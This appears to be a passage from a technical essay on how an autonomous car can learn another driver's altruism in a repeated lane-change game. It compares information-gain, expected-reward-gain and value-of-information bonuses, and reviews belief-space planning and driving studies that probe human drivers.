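Fudenberg and He also give a small example of how patience changes a player's choice. A player can stay out, which has a payoff of 0 and reveals nothing, or go in, which has a payoff of 2 or −2 depending on a response from the other player that it can't predict. If the player is slightly pessimistic and cares only about the present, it stays out forever. With their starting beliefs, a discount factor of 0.92 or more is enough for it to keep going in until the other player learns to respond well.

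People also get stuck like this. In *Learning Theory and Heterogeneous Play in a Signaling-Game Experiment*, Fudenberg and Vespa (2019) had 45 students choose 120 times between a safe $15 and an option that paid $18 or $5, depending on another participant's choice. By the end, the other participants made the favourable choice about 95% of the time, so the risky option was worth about $17.40 on average. Yet about half the students took the safe option in all of the last 20 rounds. Among students who locked in a final choice, those who chose the safe option had seen a median of 1.5 responses, compared with 51 for those who chose the risky one.

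But lack of information was only part of the reason. In another version of the experiment, the students' payoffs changed at random each round. About half the time the risky option was better whatever the other participant did, so the students took it and saw plenty of responses. In the rounds with the original payoffs, about a third still took the safe option, perhaps because they disliked risk. The difference between the two versions, about 18 percentage points, is a better estimate of how much the lack of information mattered. These students also faced a new partner each round, so the experiment is better evidence of how people learn what a population will do than of how they learn one partner's α.

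### What happens if R misjudges the payoffs

All of these inferences assume that R knows what C gives up. Suppose R thinks C gets 0 from giving way to a test, but this C is in no hurry and actually gets 2.5. Giving way then loses C 0.5 points instead of 3, and the true indifference point for the test is 0.5/3.5 = 1/7, not 1/2.

A C with α = 0.2 now gives way to the test, because giving way is worth 2.4 to it and staying ahead is worth 2.2. R still believes the indifference point is 1/2, so it concludes that α is at least 1/2 and merges ahead. But C's α is below the 5/18 needed to give way to a merge, so C stays ahead and R gets −10.

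No single α fits both replies, so R should conclude that something is wrong with its model. The noise-free update that Geary and colleagues use doesn't detect the contradiction, because it keeps R's belief within its current range. When a reply points outside that range, the belief moves to the nearest edge. R had narrowed α to between 1/2 and 1, and the refused merge implies that α is at most 5/18, so R becomes certain that α is exactly 1/2. It then predicts that C will give way to the next merge. If R followed this rule literally, it would merge ahead and lose 10 points in every later round. If R uses this update, it should also check for contradictory replies and treat them as a sign that one of its assumptions is false.

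The opposite error produces no contradiction. Suppose C is in such a hurry that its payoff for giving way to a test is −6. The true indifference point rises to 9/12 = 3/4, so a C with α = 0.6 refuses the test, even though it would give way to a merge. R concludes that α is below 1/2, merges behind from then on, and never sees evidence that it was wrong.

Experimenting more doesn't reliably solve this. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) studies a learner that keeps experimenting while it is unsure which of two models is right, though both may be wrong. If the action each model recommends produces evidence for that model, the learner eventually settles on one of them, possibly the wrong one. If each action instead produces evidence for the other model, the learner switches between them forever.

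Reasonable people can disagree about the payoffs enough to change what an action reveals about α. Geary and colleagues also use a second set for the same lane change, in which a driver gets 1 for achieving its goal, −1 for an accident it is responsible for, and 0 otherwise. If R merges ahead and C doesn't give way, both are to blame and both get −1. Even a completely selfish C would therefore give way, because 0 is better than −1. So giving way to a merge proves that α is at least 5/18 under the first set of payoffs, but proves nothing about α under the second.

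R doesn't need to get every number right. Wu and colleagues note that a follower's choices depend only on the differences between its payoffs from different replies to the same action. If C gets 10 extra points whenever R merges ahead, however C replies, the indifference point doesn't move. R can also misjudge how much each outcome matters to C, as long as it is wrong by the same factor throughout. C gives way when α/(1 − α) is at least L/G, so if every L is really twice what R thinks, every threshold on that scale doubles. R will underestimate α, but it will still be right that a C that gives way to a test will also give way to a merge. Errors are dangerous when they affect one action more than another, as when R correctly judges what C loses by giving way to a merge but misjudges what it loses by giving way to a test.

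## Deciding whether a test is worth its cost

With a uniform belief about α, R expects a lower payoff this round from testing (0.5) or merging ahead (−0.61) than from merging behind (1), but it would learn something from either of the first two. Whether that information is worth the lower payoff depends on how R can use it.

Researchers often handle this by adding a bonus for learning to each action's expected payoff. R then picks the action with the highest total:

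total = expected payoff this round + λ × bonus

The weight λ (not the λ in Levine's formula) sets how much R values learning. Geary and colleagues compare two bonuses, information gain and expected reward gain, and set λ to 1 for both. An older measure, the value of information, needs no weight, but R must know how many rounds are left to use it.

### Information gain

Information gain is the expected fall in the entropy of R's belief. Entropy measures uncertainty, and for a belief *b* it is

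H(*b*) = −∫ *b*(α) ln *b*(α) dα

A uniform belief over a range of width *w* has entropy ln *w*, so halving the range lowers the entropy by ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit for entropy measured with natural logarithms).

C's reply to a test always halves the range, so the information gain is 0.69. If R merges ahead, C gives way with probability 13/18, which lowers the entropy by 0.33, and stays ahead with probability 5/18, which lowers it by 1.28. The average is 0.59. Merging behind teaches R nothing. With λ = 1, the totals are

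merging ahead: −0.61 + 0.59 = −0.02

merging behind: 1 + 0 = 1

testing: 0.5 + 0.69 = 1.19

So R tests, but there is no particular reason to value a nat at one point. If we rewrote the payoffs in tenths of a point, the test would cost 5 units instead of 0.5, its information gain would still be 0.69, and R would merge behind instead of testing.

Information gain also wrongly ranks the test above merging ahead. The test yields more information because it splits the range more evenly, but merging ahead splits the range at the value of α where R's best action changes. Since the test also has the higher payoff, no positive λ can make R merge ahead first.

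According to *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026), information gain is exactly the right measure when an agent states probabilities and is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. If R's job were to publish forecasts of α, it should prefer the test. For other tasks, Tuisov proves that choosing by information gain can capture an arbitrarily small fraction of the available value. In the proof, an agent can look at either a fair coin, with almost no penalty for a wrong guess, or a lopsided coin, with a large penalty. The fair coin is more uncertain, so an agent choosing by information gain looks at that one.

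### Expected reward gain

Geary and colleagues designed their own bonus to count only useful information. R first adds up the expected payoffs of all its actions under its current belief:

F(*b*) = Σ E[R's payoff from the action], summed over all actions

The expected reward gain of an action is the average size of the change in F after C replies, ignoring whether F goes up or down:

J = E|F(new belief) − F(current belief)|

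Under a uniform belief, F is −0.61 + 1 + 0.5 = 0.89. Each reply changes it as follows.

| R's action | C's reply | Chance | New F | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge ahead (A) | Gives way | 72% | 5.08 | +4.19 |
| Merge ahead (A) | Stays ahead | 28% | −10 | −10.89 |
| Test (E) | Gives way | 50% | 6 | +5.11 |
| Test (E) | Stays ahead | 50% | −4.22 | −5.11 |

The average change is 6.05 for merging ahead and 5.11 for testing. With λ = 1, the totals are about 5.61 for testing, 5.44 for merging ahead and 1 for merging behind, so R tests again, by a narrow margin.

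The bonus has to ignore the direction of the change, because the possible rises and falls in R's estimates cancel on average and the bonus would otherwise always be zero. But this means that a fall in an estimate counts as a gain. Half of the bonus for merging ahead comes from the possibility that C refuses and R's estimate for merging ahead falls to −10.

### Value of information

The value of information is the expected improvement in the payoff of R's best later choice:

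V = E[best expected payoff after the reply] − best expected payoff now

It can't be negative, as Tuisov notes, because R can always ignore the reply and do what it would have done anyway.

Without more information, R's best choice is to merge behind for 1 point. If C gives way to a test, R can merge ahead for 3 points in each later round, a gain of 2. If C refuses, R's best choice for the next round is still to merge behind for 1. C gives way to a test with probability 1/2, so testing gives R an expected gain of 1/2 × 2 = 1 point in each later round, but R gives up 0.5 points now. If R merges ahead instead of testing, C gives way with probability 13/18, so the expected gain is 13/18 × 2 = 1.44 points in each later round, but R gives up 1.61 points now.

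With *n* later rounds, R's net gain compared with always merging behind is

testing first: *n* − 0.5

merging ahead first: 1.44*n* − 1.61

Geary and colleagues don't make this calculation, but it follows directly from their payoffs.

| Later rounds | Net gain from testing | Net gain from merging ahead | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | −1.61 | Merge behind |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.17 | Test |
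| 2 | 1.5 | 1.28 | Test |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.72 | Merge ahead |
| 9 | 8.5 | 11.39 | Merge ahead |

R should test C if they will meet only once or twice more, and merge ahead immediately if they will meet at least three more times. R gives up more payoff by merging ahead than by testing, but it also finds the partners who would refuse a test and still let R in.

If the rounds go on forever with discount factor δ, *n* becomes δ/(1 − δ). Testing is better than merging behind when δ is above 1/3, and merging ahead is better than testing when δ is above 5/7. At δ = 0.9, the later rounds together are worth as much as nine undiscounted rounds, so R should merge ahead.

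R could also test first and then merge ahead even if C refuses. This is never the best plan, because merging ahead at once does better against every possible C:

- If α is at least 1/2, testing first gets R 2 points and then 3, instead of 3 and 3.
- If α is between 5/18 and 1/2, R gets −1 and then 3, instead of 3 and 3.
- If α is below 5/18, R gets −1 and then −10, instead of −10 and then 1.

The test is only useful if R is prepared to take no for an answer.

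Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, treat this sort of exploration as an investment. Their agent chooses between a safe option and a risky one that is either good or bad, and trying the risky one once reveals which. The try lowers the agent's expected payoff now but raises it in every later round, so the agent explores only if it is patient enough. Psychologists vary the number of later rounds in the Horizon Task, which *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) describes. After a few instructed trials, people get either one or six free choices between slot machines. People with only one choice can't use anything they learn from it.

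Both formulas for R depend on its starting belief. Suppose R thinks low values of α are more likely, with a probability density that falls linearly from 2 at α = 0 to 0 at α = 1. The average α is then 1/3, which is closer to what Stanley and colleagues found in people. C now gives way to a merge with probability 52% and to a test with probability 25%. R should merge behind with two or fewer later rounds, test with three to five, and merge ahead with six or more. Experimenting can still be worthwhile under this more pessimistic belief, but R needs more later rounds to justify it.

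### How sure R has to be

Let *p* be the probability that C will let R in if R merges ahead. Solving 3*p* − 10(1 − *p*) > 1 gives the single-round threshold of 11/13. Above this threshold, R has no reason to do anything else before merging ahead.

If there are *n* later rounds, merging ahead also has a probability *p* of earning R 2 extra points in each of them. This lowers the threshold to

*p* > 11/(13 + 2*n*)

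That is 73% with one later round, 58% with three and 35% with nine. (With one or two later rounds, a test may still be better than either merge.)

The same formula applies after C refuses a test. By then *p* is only 4/9, so R expects 47/9 (about 5.2) points less from merging ahead than from merging behind. Merging ahead also gains R an average of 8/9 of a point in each later round, so R needs at least six later rounds to make up the loss. If it had that many, it should have skipped the test.

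### Information Sufficiency

A good bonus for testing should disappear once further knowledge would not raise R's reward. Geary and colleagues call this property Information Sufficiency and illustrate it with a smaller game in which R has two actions.

| R's action | C gives way | C refuses | Indifference point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5, −4 | −2, 1 | 5/12 |
| A2 | 1, −4 | 0, 1 | 5/6 |

Suppose R plays A1 and C gives way. R now knows that α is at least 5/12, so it can get 5 points from A1 every time. A2 can never give R more than 1 point, so R has no reason to play it, even as a test.

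Information gain doesn't reflect this. The reply to A2 splits R's original range unevenly, at 5/6, and has an information gain of 0.45. After R narrows the range to between 5/12 and 1, the same split is more even, so the information gain rises to 0.60. Information gain therefore gives R a stronger incentive to find out whether α is above 5/6 once the answer no longer matters.

Expected reward gain does better here, falling from 1.25 to 0.41. Geary and colleagues conclude that their bonus, unlike information gain, has Information Sufficiency.

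They are right about information gain, but 0.41 is still too high. R will play A1 whatever it learns from A2, so the true value of information is 0. Expected reward gain is positive because it includes the expected payoff of A2. That payoff changes from 2/7 to 1 or 0 depending on the reply, and the bonus includes this change even though R does not intend to play A2 again.

The value of information from A2 was 0 from the start. With a uniform belief, A1 is worth 2.08 and A2 is worth 0.17. If C refuses A2, A1 is still worth 1.5, so R still prefers it. All of the original 1.25 bonus therefore rewarded information R couldn't use. Neither bonus changes what R does in this game when λ is 1, because A1's payoff is so much higher. The game shows that expected reward gain moves in the right direction, but not that it leads to better choices.

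### Where expected reward gain goes wrong

In the lane-change game, the error does change R's choice. After C refuses a test, the expected payoff from merging ahead is −4.22. Adding the expected reward gain of 6.42 brings the total to 2.20, which is more than the 1 for merging behind, so R merges ahead. Testing and then merging ahead despite a refusal is never the best plan, and here it loses an expected 1.94 points compared with merging ahead immediately.

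The bonus is the same whether R will meet C again once or a hundred times, because its formula doesn't include the horizon. With λ = 1, information gain makes R test and then accept the result, which is the right plan for one or two later rounds. Expected reward gain produces a plan that does better than this only when there are at least seven later rounds.

Another problem with adding up the payoffs of all actions is that the decision depends on how finely a programmer divides R's actions. Suppose R's software lists merging ahead twice, once with the indicator on and once with it off, with identical payoffs. The game hasn't changed, but F now counts merging ahead twice. With λ = 1, the total for merging ahead rises to 10.65 and the total for testing rises to only 9.22, so R merges ahead without testing first.

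A bonus that ignores the direction of belief changes can also reward learning in small steps. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) compares bonuses for an agent that can either learn the results of four coin flips at once or learn three of them one at a time and never the fourth. Information gain favours learning all four, but a bonus based on the absolute size of each change in belief favours learning three, because several small changes add up to more than one large one.

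Expected reward gain adds up changes in payoffs instead of beliefs, but it can have a similar bias. In the lane-change game, testing and then merging ahead if refused gets an average bonus of 8.32, while merging ahead at once gets 6.05, even though R learns enough to choose its best action under both plans.

### What speaks for it all the same

Expected reward gain takes little extra computation, because R already has to work out the expected payoff of each action under each possible belief, and the bonus only requires some adding and averaging. It is also in the same units as the payoffs, so multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change R's choice. In Geary and colleagues' driving simulations, where R couldn't observe C's choice directly, the car using expected reward gain was the only one that merged ahead of a generous C.

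The one-step value of information also has both of these advantages. R takes the best expected payoff instead of adding up all the expected payoffs, so duplicate actions are no longer a problem and bad news no longer counts as a gain.

But a one-step calculation can miss a test that is useful only because it sets up another test. This happens in a third game from Geary and colleagues, though they use it to make a different point. R can choose a risky action that gives R 3 if α is at least 7/15 and −5 otherwise, a test that gives 1 if α is at least 1/3 and −1 otherwise, or a safe action that always gives 2.

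With a uniform belief, the one-step value of the test is 0, because even after a favourable reply the risky action is worth only 1.4 and R would go back to the safe one. But after a favourable reply, R gives up much less expected reward by trying the risky action. Testing first and trying the risky action only after a favourable reply beats playing safe when there are at least five later rounds, and always beats trying the risky action immediately, by 0.13 points. With λ = 1, R starts with the test under expected reward gain but plays safe under information gain.

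Expected reward gain sometimes identifies possibilities that a one-step calculation misses, but it doesn't measure whether they are worthwhile. In this game, the test would lose R points if fewer than five rounds followed it.

R can avoid both errors by working backwards from the last round. At each step, it finds the best action for every belief it might hold, using the values already calculated for later rounds. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives an example with three pulls on two slot machines. One pays 1 half the time, and the other pays 1 with an unknown probability, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Starting with the unknown machine is worth 1.67, while always playing the known one is worth 1.5. The calculation needs no separate bonus for exploring, because the later payoffs already include the value of learning.

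Garrido-Merchán adds that when other agents are present, an action may also reveal information to them, which is a disadvantage if they can use it. R has nothing to hide in the basic lane-change game because C already knows R's payoffs.

Tests that only take R time are a simpler case, and the one Tuisov mainly studies. Tuisov shows that if R can lose at most L by deciding wrongly, the one-step value of a test is at most L√(I/2), where I is the test's information gain in nats. In the lane-change game, R can lose up to 11 points by choosing wrongly, and the bound on the test's value is 6.5 points per later round, but the true value is 1. R can use the bound to rule out a test that reveals almost nothing, but it is too loose for choosing between two informative tests.

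*Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (2013) uses an earlier version of this idea, in which each action gets a bonus for the chance that learning its true value would change the agent's choice. If R applied this to each action separately, it would value the test at 0.5 points, when the test is worth 1. The bonus covers only whether testing is itself a good way to earn points, but the reply to a test is useful mainly for what R learns from it about merging ahead.

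### Setting the weight

If R uses one of the bonuses, it has to choose λ. In the lane-change game with a uniform starting belief, the plan depends on λ as follows.

| R's plan | Later rounds for which it is best | λ with information gain | λ with expected reward gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge behind | 0 | Below 0.72 | Below 0.10 |
| Test, and merge ahead only if C gives way | 1 or 2 | 0.72 to 7.6 | 0.10 to 0.81 |
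| Test, and merge ahead even if C refuses | Never | Above 7.6 | 0.81 to 1.18 |
| Merge ahead immediately | 3 or more | Never | Above 1.18 |

Geary and colleagues expected the choice of λ to matter less with their bonus, because the bonus is in the same units as the payoffs. Changing those units indeed doesn't affect R's choices, but the table doesn't otherwise support their expectation. With expected reward gain, R chooses three different tests within a fairly narrow range of λ, and at their setting of λ = 1 it chooses the plan that is never best. When λ is above about 1.5, R would even run a pointless test after a successful merge.

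Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, derive a minimum for λ, the weight on information gain. Their agent's belief converges to the truth if λ never falls below the smallest ratio of expected regret to information gain among its actions and some further conditions hold. If regret means the expected loss compared with merging behind, the ratio is 0.5/0.69 = 0.72 for testing and 1.61/0.59 = 2.73 for merging ahead. The minimum is therefore 0.72, the value of λ at which R starts testing. Li, Parashar and colleagues also find that too large a weight can slow learning and lead to unnecessary exploration.

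This guarantee is for an agent trying to learn the truth, which isn't quite R's goal. One condition is that the agent can tell the true value of α from the alternatives, which R can't do when two values produce the same replies. The minimum also changes as R learns. After C refuses a test, the only informative action left is merging ahead, and the ratio rises to 5.22/0.69, or about 7.6. A weight large enough to keep R learning would then make it merge ahead even with only one later round in which to benefit.

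*Pragmatic Curiosity* (2026) recalculates the weight as the agent learns. One part of its formula estimates the current trade-off rate between information and regret, and another lowers the weight as the agent approaches its target certainty. This is better than a fixed weight, but someone still has to choose the target, which for R depends on the payoffs and the number of rounds left.

Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, show that a fixed weight on information can fail even over a long series of trials. In active inference, an agent adds expected reward and expected information into a single score, but they point out that the core theory doesn't specify how much weight each should get. In their setting, outcomes are random and the agent learns from repeated visits. After N visits, information gain shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but the error in the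 agent's estimates shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N. The information bonus therefore fades while the estimates could still be badly wrong. The agent can then abandon the best action for good, and its total loss grows in proportion to the number of trials.

They correct this by using the square root of the information gain. When rewards are fixed, as R's payoffs are, the guarantee is still no better than for a bonus based directly on uncertainty about payoffs. The square root has an advantage when rewards keep changing in response to the agent's data.

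A similar failure happens in the lane-change game without randomness. With λ = 1, information gain makes R give up after one refused test. If C has α = 0.4, R then loses 2 points in every later round. Giving up is reasonable if R expects only one or two more rounds, but not if it expects a hundred.

It makes more sense to replace λ with the number of later rounds. *SABLE* (2026) takes this approach in a search method, weighting the information from a query by the number of evaluations left instead of by a tuned coefficient. For R, this means multiplying the one-step value of information by *n*, which gives the correct first action in the lane-change game for every horizon. In games where one test prepares for another, R has to work backwards from the last round instead. Either way, R has to estimate how often it will meet C again, but it can check that estimate against experience, which it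 can't do with λ.

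## Planning tests when actions are continuous or the interaction is long

In a game with three actions, R can work backwards from the last round and find the best plan exactly. Real driving involves far more choices, because a car can move over by any distance and change course several times a second. The exact method still defines what R should do, but no computer could finish the calculation, so researchers approximate it.

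### Planning over beliefs

The exact method treats R's belief as part of the state of the game. The value of a belief *b* with *N* rounds left is

V*N*(*b*) = the highest value, over R's actions, of E[payoff this round] + E[V*N*−1(*b*′)]

where *b*′ is R's belief after C's reply, and the value with no rounds left is zero. This is called belief-space planning. A problem in which an agent sees part of the state and has to infer the rest is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. When the hidden part is a fixed number that governs how the world responds, as α is here, researchers also call it a Bayes-adaptive decision process.

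In the lane-change game, the calculation is tiny. However R plays, its belief is always uniform over one of six ranges of α, because the only places where a reply can cut the range are 5/18 and 1/2. With three rounds left and a uniform belief from 0 to 1, the values are

merging ahead: −0.61 + (13/18 × 6) + (5/18 × 2) = 4.28

merging behind: 1 + 2.5 = 3.5

testing: 0.5 + (1/2 × 6) + (1/2 × 2) = 4.5

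R should test. Merging behind is worth 3.5 rather than 3 because R could still test in the next round. R tests only if the partner's reply could raise R's later payoffs, so the exact plan automatically satisfies Information Sufficiency.

If C's replies vary at random, R can't just narrow its range of possible values for α, and its belief about α could be any probability distribution. Even if R considers only ten values of α and rounds their probabilities to the nearest 10%, there are 92,378 possible beliefs. Rounding to the nearest 1% gives about 4 trillion. R would have to do its calculation for every belief at every combination of the two cars' positions and speeds. Searching forward from the present avoids listing every belief, but if each car has five options every 0.2 seconds, there are about 95 trillion possible sequences of actions over the next two seconds.

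Before approximating, it makes sense to find out how much learning about the other players could gain. *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants* (Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer, 2017) compared two planners in a simulated freeway lane change, one that was given every driver's hidden characteristics and one that treated all drivers as the same. The gap in performance was significant, and it is roughly the most that learning about drivers could add.

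The same check works in the lane-change game. Over ten rounds, with α drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, an R that knew α would average 24.4 points and an R that always merged behind would get 10. The best plan for an R that doesn't know α at the start averages 21.4, which is about four-fifths of the possible gain over always merging behind.

### Choosing the size of a test

With continuous actions, R also has to decide how strong a test to use. Suppose R nudges a distance *u* toward C's lane, with *u* between 0 and 1, and C drops back a distance *v*. R's payoff is *uv* − *u*²/2, because room is worth more to R the further it has moved over, but sticking out into the lane has a cost. Dropping back costs C *v*²/2. C's effective payoff is then

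−(1 − α)*v*²/2 + α(*uv* − *u*²/2)

C does best by choosing *v* = *au*, where *a* = α/(1 − α) is its weight on the pure-altruism scale. A C with α = 0.2 drops back a quarter as far as R nudges, and a C with α = 0.5 drops back the full distance. A bigger nudge makes the two easier to tell apart, and without a nudge R can't distinguish them because neither moves.

R's own payoff is (*a* − 1/2)*u*², so R should nudge as far as it can if *a* is above 1/2 (α above 1/3) and otherwise stay in its lane.

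### Adding an information bonus

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, built a planner that looks for paths to which different drivers would respond differently. It chooses the path that maximises

expected fall in entropy + λ × expected driving reward

Here λ multiplies the driving reward, not the information. The car carries out the first step of its plan, observes the driver, updates its belief and plans again. The drops in entropy at each step add up to the total drop over the plan, so the car gains nothing by spreading its learning over many small steps.

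The researchers learned a model of an attentive driver from people's driving in a simulator, then made a distracted version by reducing the weight on avoiding collisions. To plan the car's path, they assumed that the driver knows it in advance and responds in whatever way is best for the driver. The planner calculates how each type of driver's best response would change if the path changed slightly, and uses this to improve the path.

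The planner produced several tests that nobody had specifically programmed. On a highway, the car nudged into the next lane or braked in front of the driver behind it. At an intersection, it inched forward to test whether the other driver would slow down.

Sadigh and colleagues then tried it on eight people aged 21 to 26 in a driving simulator, who either watched the road or played a game on a phone. The estimated probability that a driver was attentive, averaged over a testing car and a passive one, was 66% for attentive drivers and 34% for distracted ones. The testing car's estimates were more accurate for both groups. It also backed off when a driver seemed distracted, for example by returning to its own lane.

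This is good evidence that a car can test real people, though eight is a small sample. But the test measured attention rather than altruism. A driver who brakes for a nudging car may only want to avoid a crash, and a generous driver who is looking at a phone won't brake.

The study also measured how accurate the car's beliefs were, but not whether better beliefs were worth the disruption. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), a longer version of the work, reports that testing improved efficiency too. The researchers still had to choose λ by experiment, and they warn that testing may change the driver, for instance by making a defensive driver more aggressive.

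### Letting tests emerge from the plan

In control theory, an action that both steers a system and reduces uncertainty about it has a "dual control effect". Hu and Fisac (2022), in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, distinguish two ways of planning such actions. Explicit methods, like the one Sadigh and colleagues used, add a bonus for gaining information, while implicit methods approximate the exact calculation directly, without one.

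An implicit planner has to predict how its own belief will change. Take the R from earlier that gives a 60% probability to α = 0.9 and 40% to α = 0.2, with two rounds left. If it tests now, it will know C's type in the second round, so it expects

0.8 + (0.6 × 3) + (0.4 × 1) = 3

Merging behind twice gets R 2, less than testing would, so R tests. If R's planner instead keeps the belief at 60% in its predictions, it expects to merge behind in the second round whatever C does, so testing is worth only 0.8 + 1 = 1.8. R then merges behind, even if it would have updated its belief after seeing C's reply.

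Hu and Fisac use a scenario tree to make the calculation manageable. Their planner samples a few possible values of the driver's hidden characteristics and of random disturbances, and gives each combination its own branch. It updates its belief about the driver along each branch and chooses an action for each point in the tree, so later actions can depend on what the car would have observed by then. After a few steps the tree stops branching, and the planner chooses the remaining actions without accounting for further learning.

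They prove that the resulting plan has a dual control effect, but this guarantees only that the car's actions can change its future uncertainty. The same is true of an R that merges ahead without taking information into account. Only the exact solution is sure to balance learning and performance optimally.

The simulations are more informative. Hu and Fisac compared their implicit planner with four others, including one with a carefully tuned information bonus, using 100 runs for each setting. In a highway overtaking scenario, both kept collisions low, but the planner with the bonus had consistently higher driving costs. In one run, a passive planner stayed behind the other car for the full 10 seconds, although that car's driver would have made room, while the implicit planner got past in 6 seconds.

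One of Hu and Fisac's scenarios comes close to testing altruism. At an intersection, the car has to estimate how cooperative a driver is, and a fully cooperative driver also tries to achieve the car's objective. In the four runs they describe, the car quickly identified the driver's characteristics and avoided a collision. However, all the drivers were simulated, and they mention altruism only as a possible extension.

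The method isn't safe or fast enough for real roads. The implicit planner kept its collision rate below 15% in every setting, but a real car would need a far lower rate. The planner took 0.48 seconds to plan each 0.2-second step with one other person present, and about 4 seconds with three.

If a small tree samples only α = 0.2 and α = 0.9, R will treat a refused test as proof that C is selfish, and will overlook every C that refuses a test but would give way to a merge. Looking only a few rounds ahead can also lead R to the wrong action. If R will meet C a hundred more times, it should merge ahead immediately, but if its tree covers only two later rounds, it will test, and then give up if C refuses. R can correct for the short lookahead by setting the value of each belief at the end of the tree to what it could earn from that belief over all the remaining rounds.

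### Fisher information in long repeated games

Chen and colleagues study what happens over a long series of rounds. Their leader knows the form of the follower's costs but not some of the numbers in it. After each reply, the leader finds the maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning the numbers that make all the replies so far most probable. It then chooses the action that minimises

expected cost − ρ × Fisher information

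Fisher information measures how sensitive the probabilities of different replies are to the unknown number. In the nudging example, suppose C's replies vary randomly around *au* with a standard deviation of 0.5. The Fisher information about *a* from one reply is then *u*²/0.5², or 4*u*². Because this is proportional to the square of the nudge, R learns as much from one nudge of size 1 as from 25 nudges of size 0.2.

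C's effective payoff is linear in α, which suits this method. Chen and colleagues show that the likelihood has no false peaks in such cases, so the best estimate is easy to find.

The weight ρ falls toward zero over time, so the leader tests less and less. Chen and colleagues prove that the estimate still converges to the truth, and that with quadratic costs the leader's actions converge to the Stackelberg equilibrium. They don't prove how long this takes. In 50 simulated runs of 20 rounds each, a leader that chose actions only for the information they would give got less variable estimates than one that chose at random. Less variable estimates also explain their exploring leader's early lead over the one that never explored.

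But the proofs rely on the assumption that every action is informative. Merging behind violates this assumption. Staying in lane (*u* = 0) does too, because no C drops back for a car that isn't nudging.

For example, suppose R sets ρ to 0.1 divided by the number of the round and starts with an estimate of *a* = 0.4. R nudges when its estimate plus 4ρ is above 1/2, so it makes a full nudge in the first round. In the second round, it nudges only if its new estimate is above 0.3. If *a* is really 0.8, there is a 16% chance that C's first reply is below 0.3. R then stays in its lane, learns nothing more, and never nudges again because ρ keeps falling. As a result, R loses 0.3 points in every later round.

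One simple safeguard is to require R to make a minimum number of full nudges before stopping. After nine nudges, the chance that R's estimate is on the wrong side of 1/2 is under 4%.

The rule Chen and colleagues suggest for setting ρ would make the problem worse. It cuts ρ almost to zero when the estimate has hardly changed since the previous round, on the grounds that the leader has probably learned enough. But the estimate also doesn't change when R has stopped collecting evidence. Their simulations couldn't reveal this because both parts of the leader's action had to be between 10 and 100, so the leader could never leave the follower alone.

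If C makes mistakes in the way their follower does, merging behind in the original lane-change game does reveal something about C's generosity, because dropping back is less bad for a generous C, so it makes that mistake more often. But learning this way can be extremely slow. If C is fairly careful (the coefficient that controls its mistakes is 5), even a C with α = 0.9 would drop back only about once in 1,100 rounds, so R would probably never benefit from the guarantee, even though it holds.

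The unknown parameters in these simulations were in the follower's own cost function, not its altruism. R may not be able to estimate both. If dropping back lowers C's payoff by *cv*²/2, with *c* unknown, C's best reply is (*a*/*c*)*u*. By nudging C repeatedly, R can estimate the ratio *a*/*c* as precisely as it likes, but it can't tell whether C is generous or just loses little by dropping back.

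### Other ways to score information

In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023) have the car choose the actions it expects to change its current belief the most. They measure the change by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the current belief and the belief the car expects to hold after carrying out its plan. This divergence compares each belief with the average of the two. It is 0 if the beliefs are identical and ln 2, or about 0.69, if they don't overlap at all.

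In the lane-change game with a uniform belief, the expected divergence is 0.22 for testing, 0.18 for merging ahead and 0 for merging behind. Information gain ranks them in the same order, and both measures have the weakness of rewarding information that R can't use.

In their simulations, a car travelling at 20 m/s estimated how fast the driver behind wanted to go. Watching wasn't enough, because the driver wanted to go 25 m/s but couldn't show this while stuck behind the car. After 50 seconds, a car that alternated between 5 seconds of watching and 5 seconds of probing put the most weight on 23.56 m/s, while a passive car settled on 19.86 m/s.

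The car was then programmed to slow down and block the driver if its estimate of the driver's desired speed was above 23 m/s. It did so, and the driver moved to the faster lane and ended up travelling about 20% faster. The estimate was only 0.56 m/s above the threshold, so a slightly higher threshold would have prevented the manoeuvre.

In a second scenario, the probing car estimated that the driver wanted to keep a gap of about 48 m, while the passive car estimated about 109 m. Wang and colleagues report an average of about 42 m for cars at a similar speed on a US highway. These are preferences about driving, not about other people's payoffs. The only baselines were passive cars, so the results don't show that challenging a belief works better than reducing its entropy.

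Palafox, Li and colleagues (2026) try to replace these separate scores with a general one in *Generalized Information Gathering Under Dynamics Uncertainty*. They use directed information, which measures how much information one sequence gives about another while respecting the order of events. The planner can use any rule for updating beliefs and any model in which the next state depends only on the present state and random noise.

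They prove that under some simplifying assumptions, their score reduces to mutual information, which is another name for information gain. In the nudging example, if R's uncertainty about *a* has variance *s*², the score for one nudge is

½ ln(1 + 4*u*²*s*²)

The 4*u*² is the Fisher information from before, so bigger nudges are more informative under both methods. But this score also depends on how uncertain R already is. With *s* = 0.5, a full nudge scores 0.35 nats, and the score falls toward zero as *s* shrinks.

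One simplifying assumption is that the belief stays fixed while the planner looks ahead. Palafox and colleagues made this assumption in their experiments, so their planner can't account for the value of a test that prepares for a better one later.

In two of the experiments, an agent tried to escape a pursuer whose costs it didn't know. Putting more weight on information gave the agent more accurate estimates and better predictions, but the researchers didn't report whether it got better at escaping. In one of these games, a passive agent learned more than one acting at random, perhaps because the best actions for escaping were also informative.

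### Which method to use

If R can reduce its choices to a few manoeuvres, it should usually solve the problem exactly. Suppose it has ten manoeuvres, each with one indifference point, and C always picks its best reply. R's belief can then be one of 66 ranges. Planning 100 rounds ahead means evaluating 66,000 combinations of belief, manoeuvre and round, which a computer can do almost instantly. R therefore doesn't need an information bonus, whose weight it would have to guess.

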